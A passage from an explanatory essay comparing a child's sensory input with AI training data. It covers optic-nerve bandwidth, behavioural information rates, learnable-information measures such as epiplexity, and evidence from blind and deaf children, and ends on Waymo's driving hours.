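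The last row reverses the result because it counts the model's visual training data. Byrnes argued in his comment that a comparison that includes what a child sees should also include the images and video that leading models train on, which he guessed would add a lot of bytes. Developers rarely publish that amount, but LeCun's own slides give a million hours of video for V-JEPA 2. A high-definition stream takes about 5 million bits per second, according to Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times. At that rate, a million hours come to 2,250 terabytes, nearly 18 times what the child's eyes have sent to the brain.

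That figure is only a rough guide, because it measures the storage size of a video stream, whereas the child's total is based on an information rate with the noise removed. V-JEPA 2 also trained on small, low-resolution frames, and one public version probably processed only about 170,000 hours of video. Those hours would still come to about 380 terabytes as high-definition video, three times the child's total. V-JEPA 2 and DeepSeek's model are separate systems, so the last row describes a hypothetical model trained on both collections.

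The result in the last row is consistent with LeCun's conclusion, since he wants developers to train on video. But V-JEPA 2 has already trained on more visual data than a four-year-old has received, so the amount of visual data can't explain why machines still fail at the tasks he lists, such as clearing a dinner table. LeCun's own explanation also depends on how a system learns.

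## How much of the visual signal can be learned from

A four-year-old's optic nerves have delivered about 126 terabytes, according to the estimate scaled up from guinea pigs. This total counts information again each time another nerve fiber repeats it, and it includes much that the child could have predicted. Removing the repetition between fibers lowers the total by 10% to 90%. Counting only the information people act on lowers it to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of the original figure, but a child can learn from input without acting on it.

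### Repetition between nerve fibers

Neighboring ganglion cells send partly the same message because they respond to overlapping patches of the scene. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, measured this overlap in salamanders. They recorded many ganglion cells at once with an array of electrodes while the retinas responded to films, mostly of woodland. For each pair of cells, they calculated

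redundancy = (I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂) / (the smaller of I₁ and I₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the amounts of information each cell conveys about the film on its own, and I₁₂ is the amount they convey together. The result is 0 if the cells convey entirely different information and 1 if one adds nothing to the other.

Redundancy reached 50 percent in some of the 1,838 pairs of ganglion cells, but most pairs were nearly independent, even when the cells were close together. Small overlaps still add up, because a ganglion cell has more than a thousand neighbors within half a millimeter. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that a typical cell is more than 5 percent redundant with each of 114 neighbors, and that the retina sends each piece of visual information about ten times.

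Dividing the child's 126 terabytes by ten leaves about 13 terabytes. DeepSeek's corpus is 16.5 terabytes at one bit per character, so removing repetition from both would make the two amounts roughly equal again.

The factor of ten is extrapolated from pairs of cells, though. Mukamel and Schnitzer explain in *Retinal Coding of Visual Scenes* (2005) that it assumes each neighbor repeats an independently chosen part of a cell's message. They consider this reasonable, but the recordings don't test it. If all 114 neighbors repeated the same 10 percent of the message, the other 90 percent would be unique, and the child's total would fall only to about 113 terabytes.

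Human retinas may also repeat less information than salamander retinas do. When Puchalla and colleagues replaced the films with a randomly flickering checkerboard, which has hardly any patterns, the estimated repetition was almost as high. Most of the repetition therefore seems to come from the retina's wiring, which differs between species. According to Zheng and Meister, a single cell of each type covers each point in a primate's visual field, with very little overlap. Cells of different types can still convey some of the same information, but the salamander figure is a poor guide to how much.

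### Repetition from one moment to the next

Most scenes change little within a fraction of a second, and video compression takes advantage of this. At 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits per second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives roughly 8 million bits per second for a high-quality YouTube stream, about 1/190 as much.

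The compression software stores a complete frame only now and then. For the frames in between, it mostly records how blocks of the picture have moved and what else has changed. It also discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, so the factor of 190 overstates how much of the video was predictable.

Dividing the child's 126 terabytes by 190 would be a mistake, because the retina already reduces the signal by about that factor between the cones and the optic nerve. Many ganglion cells respond mainly to changes in light, so a still scene produces fewer spikes than a moving one. The repetition left in the nerve's signal occurs over longer periods, and ordinary video compression doesn't remove it either.

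### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister start from behavior instead of the eye. They take a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Shannon's figure of one bit per character applies here because typists rely on the predictability of the text and slow down sharply when typing random characters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist presses the keys, because that doesn't affect the text.

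Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar rates, so slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a memory champion memorized one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second.

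Zheng and Meister found comparable rates in studies of many other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

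Ten is an approximate figure for rates that differ by a factor of ten. Some of that variation comes from how the rates were estimated. For example, the estimated rate for speaking is three times the rate for listening, even though listeners keep up with speakers, because the two figures use different estimates of how predictable speech is.

A four-year-old has been awake for 57.6 million seconds, which at 10 bits per second comes to 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes. A transcript of the words the average Denver child has heard by that age would be larger, at about 100 megabytes. The 72-megabyte estimate is high in one respect, because it applies an expert typist's rate even to a newborn.

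Many people find such a low rate hard to believe because they seem to see a whole scene in rich detail, which Zheng and Meister call an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the center of gaze, and the rest seems sharp because we can look at any part of it at will. They also consider an artist known for drawing entire cities after a helicopter ride. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings after 45 minutes in the air, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he took in about 10,000 bits, or 4 bits per second.

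### Two bits from a striped room

The visual system might also learn from scenes that a person never consciously notices. Zheng and Meister argue that this adds very little, and their example is a well-known experiment with kittens. Researchers raised the animals in surroundings painted with vertical black and white stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Because a kitten tilts its head, it saw edges up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees. In ordinary surroundings, it would have seen edges across the full 180 degrees. The information in this change is

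log₂(180 / 40) ≈ 2.2 bits

Even if the kitten's brain had adapted perfectly to the stripes, it would have learned only about two bits, because it takes about two yes-or-no questions to identify which 40-degree range of orientations the kitten sees.

Zheng and Meister say the number is small because the statistics of natural images are nearly the same everywhere in the visual field, so an animal can learn them once and apply them everywhere. The statistics do vary somewhat, since the sky is usually above and the ground below, but the conclusion about edges doesn't depend on their being uniform. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules, each of which handles a small patch of the scene. Even if every module had to learn the range of angles separately, the total would be about 22,000 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes.

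A bigger weakness is that the example measures only one simple property of a striped room, where there is little else to learn. Puchalla and colleagues point out that natural scenes also contain regularities in how objects move and in extended patterns such as edges, which a frequency spectrum doesn't describe. Recognizing a cup from any side requires knowledge of this kind. Zheng and Meister compare the visual system to convolutional neural networks, which apply the same filters across a whole image, but convolutional networks that recognize objects commonly have millions of parameters. The kitten example shows that learning the range of edge angles takes few bits, but it doesn't show how many bits it takes to learn to see.

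### What a rate of behavior leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate ignores unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told Zimmer that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, also described the finding to Scientific American as a speed limit on conscious thoughts.

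Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the method counts only the choice of which face of a Rubik's Cube to turn, and excludes positioning the fingers, stabilizing the grip and correcting by touch. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, roughly estimates that describing posture takes about 465 bits per second, if 14 groups of joints can each take one of 10 positions and the positions are updated 10 times a second. This estimate overstates the information, because a knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier. It also leaves out most of the fine control that Sauerbrei has in mind.

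| What the count includes | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Both optic nerves, at the measured rate | 17.5 million | 126 terabytes |
| The same, if each message is sent ten times | 1.75 million | 12.6 terabytes |
| Posture, by the rough calculation above | 465 | 3.3 gigabytes |
| Choices in conscious tasks | 10 | 72 megabytes |

Including movement can raise the behavioral total considerably, but by this estimate it is still thousands of times smaller than the total for the optic nerves.

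A more basic objection is that the rate of behavior does not measure the rate of learning. The typist needs only one bit per character because they already know English from years of earlier input, which the calculation leaves out. Similarly, a language model that writes 50 tokens a second at about four bits each outputs about 200 bits per second, whether it trained on one trillion tokens or 33 trillion.

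The information people use also changes from moment to moment. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes a driver whose eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer, each of which requires a different 10 bits. The driver may use only one source at a time but must have learned to interpret all of them.

Zheng and Meister apply their limit to learning, and say that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how unconscious input could bypass it. Their evidence on how fast people take in information comes largely from memory contests, which require exact recall of random digits or cards. A child learning to see doesn't have to recall particular scenes, only to get better at interpreting new ones, so the contests don't show how fast that kind of learning can happen.

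### Redundancy as material for learning

In machines, self-supervised learning already extracts knowledge from sensory data without acting on it. In his 2024 social media post, LeCun answered the objection that vision is mostly redundant by arguing that self-supervised learning needs redundancy to find structure in data. A model can predict the hidden part of a picture only if the visible part contains clues to it, so it can predict nothing once a compression program has removed all such clues.

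On this view, watching offers far more to learn from than rewards or labels do. LeCun (2022) estimates in slides that reinforcement learning provides a few bits for some samples and human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. A single 224-by-224-pixel color frame contains 1.2 million bits before compression, and a model predicting the frame can get any of them wrong.

LeCun is right that redundant data can be useful, so dividing the child's total by ten or more could remove patterns the child learns from. But redundant data isn't useful in proportion to its amount. A child who stared at a blank wall for a year would receive an almost entirely redundant signal and learn almost nothing from it. The raw byte count therefore can't measure how much the child could learn.

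### Information that a limited learner can use

Entropy doesn't measure how much can be learned from a signal either, because random noise has the most entropy and a viewer would learn nothing from it. A high-definition screen showing random static produces 1.5 billion incompressible bits per second. In about eight days, it would display as much information, in Shannon's sense, as a four-year-old's optic nerves have delivered.

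A related measure, mutual information, is how much one thing reveals about another. It handles noise correctly but assumes that the recipient has unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans even though an opponent who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

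Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of models that a particular learner could use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the formula for the V-information that data X provides about an outcome Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the learner's uncertainty about Y, in bits, when the best model in V can't use the data. H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the best model in V can use the data.

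Suppose a fleet will land at one of four beaches, all equally likely, and the defenders intercept an encrypted message naming the beach. Their uncertainty is two bits before they try to read it.

| Defenders | Uncertainty after the message | V-information |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Limited computing power, no key | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Limited computing power, can rule out two beaches | 1 bit | 1 bit |
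| Limited computing power, with the key | 0 bits | 2 bits |

V-information equals mutual information for defenders with unlimited computing power, but for the others it depends on what they can do with the message. Decrypting it adds no information about the beach but raises their V-information from zero to two bits. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing can make existing information more usable without creating any. The retina may do something similar. It passes on far fewer bits than it receives, but those bits may be easier for the brain to use, which a byte count would not measure.

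Applying this measure to a child would require choosing an outcome, Y, and a set of models, V. A single question such as "Is there a dog in this scene?" would be a workable Y, but a child is learning to answer many questions. V is also hard to choose because researchers don't know which models a child's brain could form.

### Structure and randomness

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, doesn't need a chosen outcome. It divides the information in a dataset into structure that a learner can build into a model and details that remain unpredictable. The calculation considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a computing limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

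|P| + E[log₂(1 / P(X))]

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits it takes to record the data using the program's predictions. The two parts of the smallest sum are

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂(1 / P*(X))]

An invented example with three files of a million bits each shows how the division works.

| File | Length of the best program (epiplexity) | Bits left to record (time-bounded entropy) |
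|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 100 | 0 |
| Random bits | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Complex patterns with some noise | 50,000 | 400,000 |

For the third file, a 100-bit program that treats the data as random would need 1,000,100 bits in all. The longer program lowers the total to 450,000 bits, even counting its own length. A longer program can't lower the total for random bits, so their epiplexity stays tiny despite their high entropy.

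Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A simple version of their method records how many bits the network needs for each new piece of data as training proceeds. It then adds up how far these values lie above the network's final level:

epiplexity ≈ sum over training steps of (bits needed at that step − bits needed by the final network)

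The number of bits never falls for random data, and it falls quickly and then stops for very simple data, so the sum is small in both cases. The sum is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule, based on each cell's own state and those of its two neighbors. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict it perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and this data had by far the most epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and produce rows of the same storage size.

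Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small photographs, using the same number of tokens for each. The photographs contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99 percent of their information was random detail such as the exact values of pixels. The text had the most epiplexity. In an estimate for a trillion tokens of each kind, text again had the most, and video had less than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar.

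These results count against using raw bytes to compare a child with a language model, since a byte of text seems to contain far more learnable structure than a byte of video. But they don't show how to convert between bytes of text and video for children, because epiplexity depends on the learner, and these networks had to predict pixels or codes for image patches. When Finzi and colleagues used codes that discard some fine detail, the epiplexity of images rose substantially. V-JEPA's abstract descriptions discard even more detail. A child's brain may discard different details, and nobody has estimated the epiplexity of what a child sees.

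The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of the same chess games, with the final position listed either after the moves or before them. Both sets of records took up the same number of bytes. The records with the position first were harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on them were later better at judging which player had the advantage.

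### Training on simulated grids

If learnable structure matters more than subject matter, a language model might benefit from data that contains no language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated grids of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell has one of ten states, and a small neural network with random settings determines its next state from the cells around it. Every sequence of grids follows a different rule, so a model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers turned each two-by-two block into a token and discarded sequences that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less.

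Some models trained first on 164 million grid tokens, and others on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. All of them then had the same main training on about 9 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models that started with grids ended up with about 5 percent lower perplexity than those that started with web text. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, and a 5 percent reduction is about 0.07 bits per token. The grids can't have helped more by containing more information. Each grid token represents a block with 10,000 possible patterns, or at most 13.3 bits, so all the grid tokens together contain at most about 270 megabytes. The web text contains roughly 800 megabytes at four bits per token.

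Models later trained on computer code did better if they had first trained on simpler grids, while those later trained on web text or mathematics did better if they had first trained on more complex ones.

Later work has weakened the result considerably. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and found a 5.4 percent improvement over a model trained only on text. They then changed the size of the random initial values in the models' token representations. This improved the text-only model by 9 percent, and the grids' advantage disappeared. They also kept total computation fixed while varying how much of it was used for grids and how much for text. Models trained partly on grids never predicted text better than the model trained only on text.

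Stern and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, but they identify a possible flaw in it. Earlier experiments, including those by Lee and colleagues, treated the first batch of text as a separate stage and reset part of the training software before the main stage. When Stern's group did this, the models that started with text ended up worse, so the reset may explain some of the grids' advantage over text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) is more favorable to starting with synthetic data. It concludes that the benefits persist in larger models but don't come from learning grammar better.

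The grids did help in one of Stern's tests even with the better starting values. Training on grids first improved a model's predictions when it had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. The smaller amounts are roughly what a child hears in the first several years, so data without language may be most useful to a learner that gets about as much language as a child. However, grids are very different from the scenes a child sees, and the models in these tests had no other experience.

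## What blind and deaf learners show about sensory data

In his 2026 comment, Byrnes writes that blind and deafblind people are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. He takes this as evidence against explaining human intelligence by abundant sensory data. If the amount of visual data explained how much people learn, someone born blind should learn far less than someone who can see. Byrnes adds that a chart comparing people's sensory data with a language model's training data should include blind and deafblind people.

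Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than his 200 million tokens, yet still have fully general intelligence. Neither writer cites a study. Most of the relevant research measures vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of objects instead of intelligence as a whole, and it supports the argument about blindness better than the one about deafness.

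### How much data a blind person lacks

Byrnes's figure of more than 99 percent for vision's share of sensory data is probably too high. The share is about 89 percent by Zimmermann's estimates, which Xie and Alanwar reproduce. It rises to 94 percent if both optic nerves are counted at the rate scaled up from guinea pigs. It passes 99 percent if vision is counted at the cones and the other senses at their nerves, but that compares different stages of processing.

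Using the 94 percent figure, a sighted four-year-old has received about 135 terabytes through all the senses and a blind four-year-old about 9, which is still about 90,000 times the size of a transcript of everything the child has heard. Comparing blind and sighted people can therefore show what visual data contributes, but it can't show whether language alone would be enough.

The test is weaker if LeCun is right that touch and hearing have nearly as much bandwidth as vision. A blind person would then lack only a third to a half of the total sensory data, and the estimates for touch are too uncertain to rule this out.

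### Vocabulary and grammar in blind children

Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, studied 40 children born blind, aged 7 to 57 months, who had no other diagnosed disability. Parents marked the words their child said on a standard checklist. The researchers used records of 6,574 sighted children to find the age at which a typical sighted child says that many words. For example, a blind 30-month-old who says 300 words matches a typical sighted 25-month-old and is five months behind.

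The blind children were 7.2 months behind on average, but they ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind. About a fifth were ahead of the typical sighted child, compared with the half we would expect if blindness made no difference.

The delay grew by about two weeks with each month of age, so the children were not catching up during these years. Part of that growth may be an artifact, since a delay can't be longer than the child's age. Blind adults perform about as well as sighted adults on many language tasks, and faster on some, which suggests that blind children eventually catch up, though nobody has established when.

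It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from missing visual data. Children whose blindness originated in the eyes were about 4 months behind, while those with conditions affecting the central nervous system were 12 months behind. Children who perceived some light were 5 months behind, and those who perceived none were 12. With so few children, both differences could be due to chance.

Some of the most useful things a sighted child sees, such as the direction of a speaker's gaze, would take very few bytes to record. Parents often name what a child is looking at, and children follow a speaker's gaze or point at something to hear its name. A blind child can't follow a gaze, and the parents can't tell from the child's gaze what the child is attending to. The review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026) reports that blind children are slower to develop joint attention,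 in which two people attend to the same thing and to each other.

Blind children learn largely the same kinds of words as sighted children. When Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson compared blind and sighted children with spoken vocabularies of the same size, they found no significant difference in word length, part of speech, topic or concreteness. The two groups also said similar numbers of words that sighted adults rate as mainly visual. Many of these words, such as "playground", name things a child can also hear and touch.

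Words for things that only sight reveals are harder for blind children. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children were much less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see", but the groups did not differ significantly on sound words such as "moo" or abstract words such as "tomorrow".

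Grammar seems to develop along with vocabulary. A conference poster, *The Interdependence of Vocabulary & Morphosyntax Development in Blind and Sighted Children*, reports that both are about half a year late in blind children, whose grammar matches that of sighted children who know as many words. Pronouns are one exception. According to *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, blind children start using them productively only at around age four and often swap "I" and "you".

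### What blind adults know about appearance

Blind adults know a great deal about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and color. The table shows how closely the two groups' piles agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also shows how consistently sighted people described each feature in words, on a scale from 0 to 1.

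| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on color, the feature of an animal's appearance that is easiest to put into words. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

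The blind participants' knowledge was also less detailed. Their average ranking of animals by size was nearly identical to that of sighted people, but individual blind participants agreed with a sighted reference group only 50 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for sighted participants. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports, for example, that both groups in this work judged elephants larger than cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

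People can infer some facts about color too. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy tale book to have more colors than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that colors grab a child's attention. Blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people.

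The researchers asked a text-only version of GPT-4 the same questions, and its answers correlated at 0.5 with those of each group. Language therefore contains a good deal of information about color, but the blind participants' estimates were closer to the sighted group's than GPT-4's were.

These gaps concern knowledge tied to one sense. Getting the color of a hippopotamus wrong is weak evidence about someone's ability to reason, and the blind participants in both studies inferred many facts they had never observed. This fits Byrnes's and Patel's view that general intelligence doesn't depend on sight, although neither study tested intelligence directly.

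### Deaf children with early and late access to language

In his point about deaf people, Patel assumes that signing and reading supply much less language than hearing does. He gives no count, and the assumption probably isn't true of every deaf child. A child whose deaf parents sign fluently has full access to a language from birth. But most deaf children have hearing parents, who may have to learn to sign alongside the child, or the child may wait months or years for a cochlear implant, a device that gives partial hearing.

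Campbell, Davis and colleagues studied both situations. They matched each child who had late access to language with two children who had early access and a similar vocabulary. In the table, "ASL" means American Sign Language.

| Group | Children | Average age | Average time with language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, ASL from birth | 72 | 26 months | 26 months |
| Deaf, ASL from 6 to 42 months of age | 36 | 39 months | 22 months |
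| Hearing, English from birth | 40 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Deaf, English after a cochlear implant | 20 | 35 months | 21 months |

The late signers were about 13 months older than early signers with the same vocabulary, but the two groups had spent a similar amount of time with language. The late signers' extra months of visual data had not made up for the language they missed. The children with implants show the same pattern, but that comparison is weaker because the records of hearing children covered only ages 16 to 30 months, so an older deaf child could be paired only with a younger hearing one.

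In a further analysis that combined the groups and accounted for age, the odds that a child said a given word were about six times higher with early access to language. Late access reduced the use of abstract and visual words to a similar extent, so it seems to slow word learning generally.

Nicaraguan Sign Language is better evidence for Patel's argument. Xie and Alanwar describe how deaf children at a newly expanded school turned the improvised gestures they used at home into a language with its own grammar within two cohorts. They cannot have received anything like 200 million tokens of it, because it didn't yet exist. But adults who had learned only its early form as children did worse on tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs. Limited early language may therefore have lasting effects even on someone with normal sight.

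### Deafblind learners

Deafblind people would provide the strongest test, but the evidence about them is much thinner. Byrnes's statement that they are as competent as other people is an observation, not a research finding. A study that Neuroscience News reported in 2020 found that grammar is widespread in communication by touch. So a language can work without sight or hearing, but this doesn't show how much data a person needs to learn one.

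Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind learner, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and became a successful author. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, when she had already begun to speak. By then she had been awake for roughly 6,000 hours, enough for her optic nerves to deliver about 47 terabytes. Her education shows how much a person can learn through touch after 19 months of sight and hearing, but not what someone deafblind from birth would learn.

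### Can other senses or evolution make up the difference?

Other senses can take over some of the work of a missing one. Society for Neuroscience's *Blind People Perceive Touch Faster than Those with Sight* (2010) reports that people born blind detect touch more quickly than sighted people. Xie and Alanwar note that people born blind use the part of the brain that normally handles vision to process sentences. They also describe blind people who learned to "see" through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs.

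What people learn through one sense can also speed up learning through another. Medical Xpress (2011) describes children who had recently gained sight. At first, they did little better than guessing when asked to pick out by sight an object they had just held. In one case, performance improved dramatically within a week, without any training. Healthy optic nerves deliver about 0.7 terabytes in a week, less than 1 percent of a four-year-old's total. Recognizing faces took much longer, between six months and a year.

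Other people's descriptions are a second substitute for sight. Sighted people's speech passes on some of what they saw, so blind people benefit from visual data that somebody else received. Sight therefore contributes to what blind people know, but this doesn't justify measuring data in bytes. If a few sentences can replace hours of looking, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from them.

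A third reply is that evolution has prepared the human brain for several senses, so it may need less data from any one of them. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that adults born blind have brain networks specialized for living things, as sighted adults do. Evolution could explain this, but blind people could also develop these networks by learning about animals through language. If the preparation is inherited, the amount of data people receive in childhood would explain less of what they know.

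### Adding images to child-sized language models

Researchers can run the opposite experiment on machines by giving a language model images as well as text. The BabyLM challenge had a track for this, with an official dataset of 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. At 224 by 224 pixels, the uncompressed images would take up about 440 gigabytes, roughly 800 times as much as 100 million words of text.

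The results were disappointing. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports only one entry for the image track. The table compares that entry's scores with those of the organizers' baseline models. All of the models trained under the 100-million-word limit.

| Model | Training data | Language score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, best version | Text | 63.0 | not tested |
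| GPT-2 | Text | 55.4 | not tested |
| Flamingo | Text and captioned images | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| GIT | Text and captioned images | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| BitMar, the only entry | Text and captioned images | 49.0 | 26.7 |

The image-trained baselines did about as well on language as GPT-2 and clearly worse than GPT-BERT. These models differ in design, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the images. The captions, which may be poorer material for learning grammar, also replaced half of the conversations and books.

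In 2026, the BabyLM organizers dropped the separate image track because it had attracted too few entries and none had beaten the baselines (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Some models described in workshop papers did beat the baselines, including those in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025). But the models in that paper fell behind on text-only grammar tests, and the researchers tried to recover the lost ability by averaging the models' parameters with those of a text-only model.

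*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) avoided the problem with captions by keeping the text the same. A language model normally starts with random numbers to represent each token. For tokens that appeared in labels for parts of images, Bylinina replaced these with numbers derived from the images. The models then trained only on text, about 10 million words. Across nine versions, the change had no consistent effect on grammar, but it improved knowledge of objects' properties every time, by an average of 1.3 percentage points.

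A second test used pairs of sentences about visible properties, such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". The models with visual starting values chose the sensible sentence 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the text-only models, and the gain was largest for color. This resembles what is seen in blind adults, whose grammar is sound but whose knowledge of color differs from that of sighted people. However, Bylinina couldn't show that the gain came from the words with visual starting values, because these were also the most frequent words.

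Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how a model takes in language. Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, found that training with images helped text-based models group words by meaning but did not help speech-based models do so. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), models predicted words in a dialogue better when the accompanying image showed the right object, though the effect was slightly weaker than when text described the surroundings.

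The way a model processes images matters as well. The advantage Frank and colleagues found for vision encoders trained on internet photographs held even when they tested word learning on frames from BabyView. The models learned words from the same paired video and speech in both cases.

### What a missing byte costs

Bytes provide a common unit for comparing the effects of blindness and late access to language. By age two, a sighted child's optic nerves have delivered about 63 terabytes that a blind child has not received. The blind children in the vocabulary study, who were two years old on average, were about seven months behind sighted children. The late signers began learning a language about 16 months after birth. At the rate of speech in an average Denver home, they had missed about 6.4 million words by then, or 34 megabytes of text. They were about 13 months older than early signers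 with the same vocabulary.

The blind children lacked almost two million times as many bytes as the deaf children, yet their delay was shorter. The comparison is rough because it estimates signing from hearing children's word counts and the two studies measured delay differently, but these problems could hardly account for a factor of two million.

Vocabulary tests should also depend more on language than on sight. On a test of animal colors, the late signers, who can see the animals, would probably do better than blind people with much more language. Adding up the bytes from both sources would predict neither result. A byte count can describe how much data a person received, but how much that data contributed to learning depends on what the person was learning.

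This evidence leaves open whether a learner needs some sensory data beyond language. Blind children can still handle a cup and hear it fall, but a text-only model can't do either. LeCun could therefore be right that machines need data from the physical world, even though children can learn a language with a small fraction of the usual amount of sensory data. The figure of 9 terabytes for a blind four-year-old is an estimate of how much was enough for one group of learners, and nobody knows how much less would do.

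## Deciding when the count begins and whether repetition counts

A ratio between two amounts of training data in the same unit can still mislead if one count begins earlier or includes more of what the learner did. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the data behind Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars with a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice, with or without the 16 years of experience before it. Depending on what the counts include, Waymo has from 6 times to 80 million times as many hours as the teenager.

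### A teenager's practice and a self-driving car's miles

A 16-year-old has lived through about 78,000 of the 90,000 waking hours in a childhood. The LessWrong post that recalculates LeCun's figures treats those hours as pretraining and driving lessons as fine-tuning, a short final stage of training on one task.

Waymo's driving experience can also be totaled in several ways. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by human safety drivers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the miles its cars have driven themselves and tens of billions more in simulation. The cars had passed 300 million miles on the road by October 2026, according to the Chinese news item *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026).

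The table converts miles to hours at 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in the recorded human driving. It uses 20 billion simulated miles, the low end of "tens of billions".

| Waymo's experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 78,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | 447,000 | 22,000 times | 6 times |
| Autonomous road miles | 24 million | 1.2 million times | 310 times |
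| Simulated miles | 1.6 billion | 80 million times | 21,000 times |

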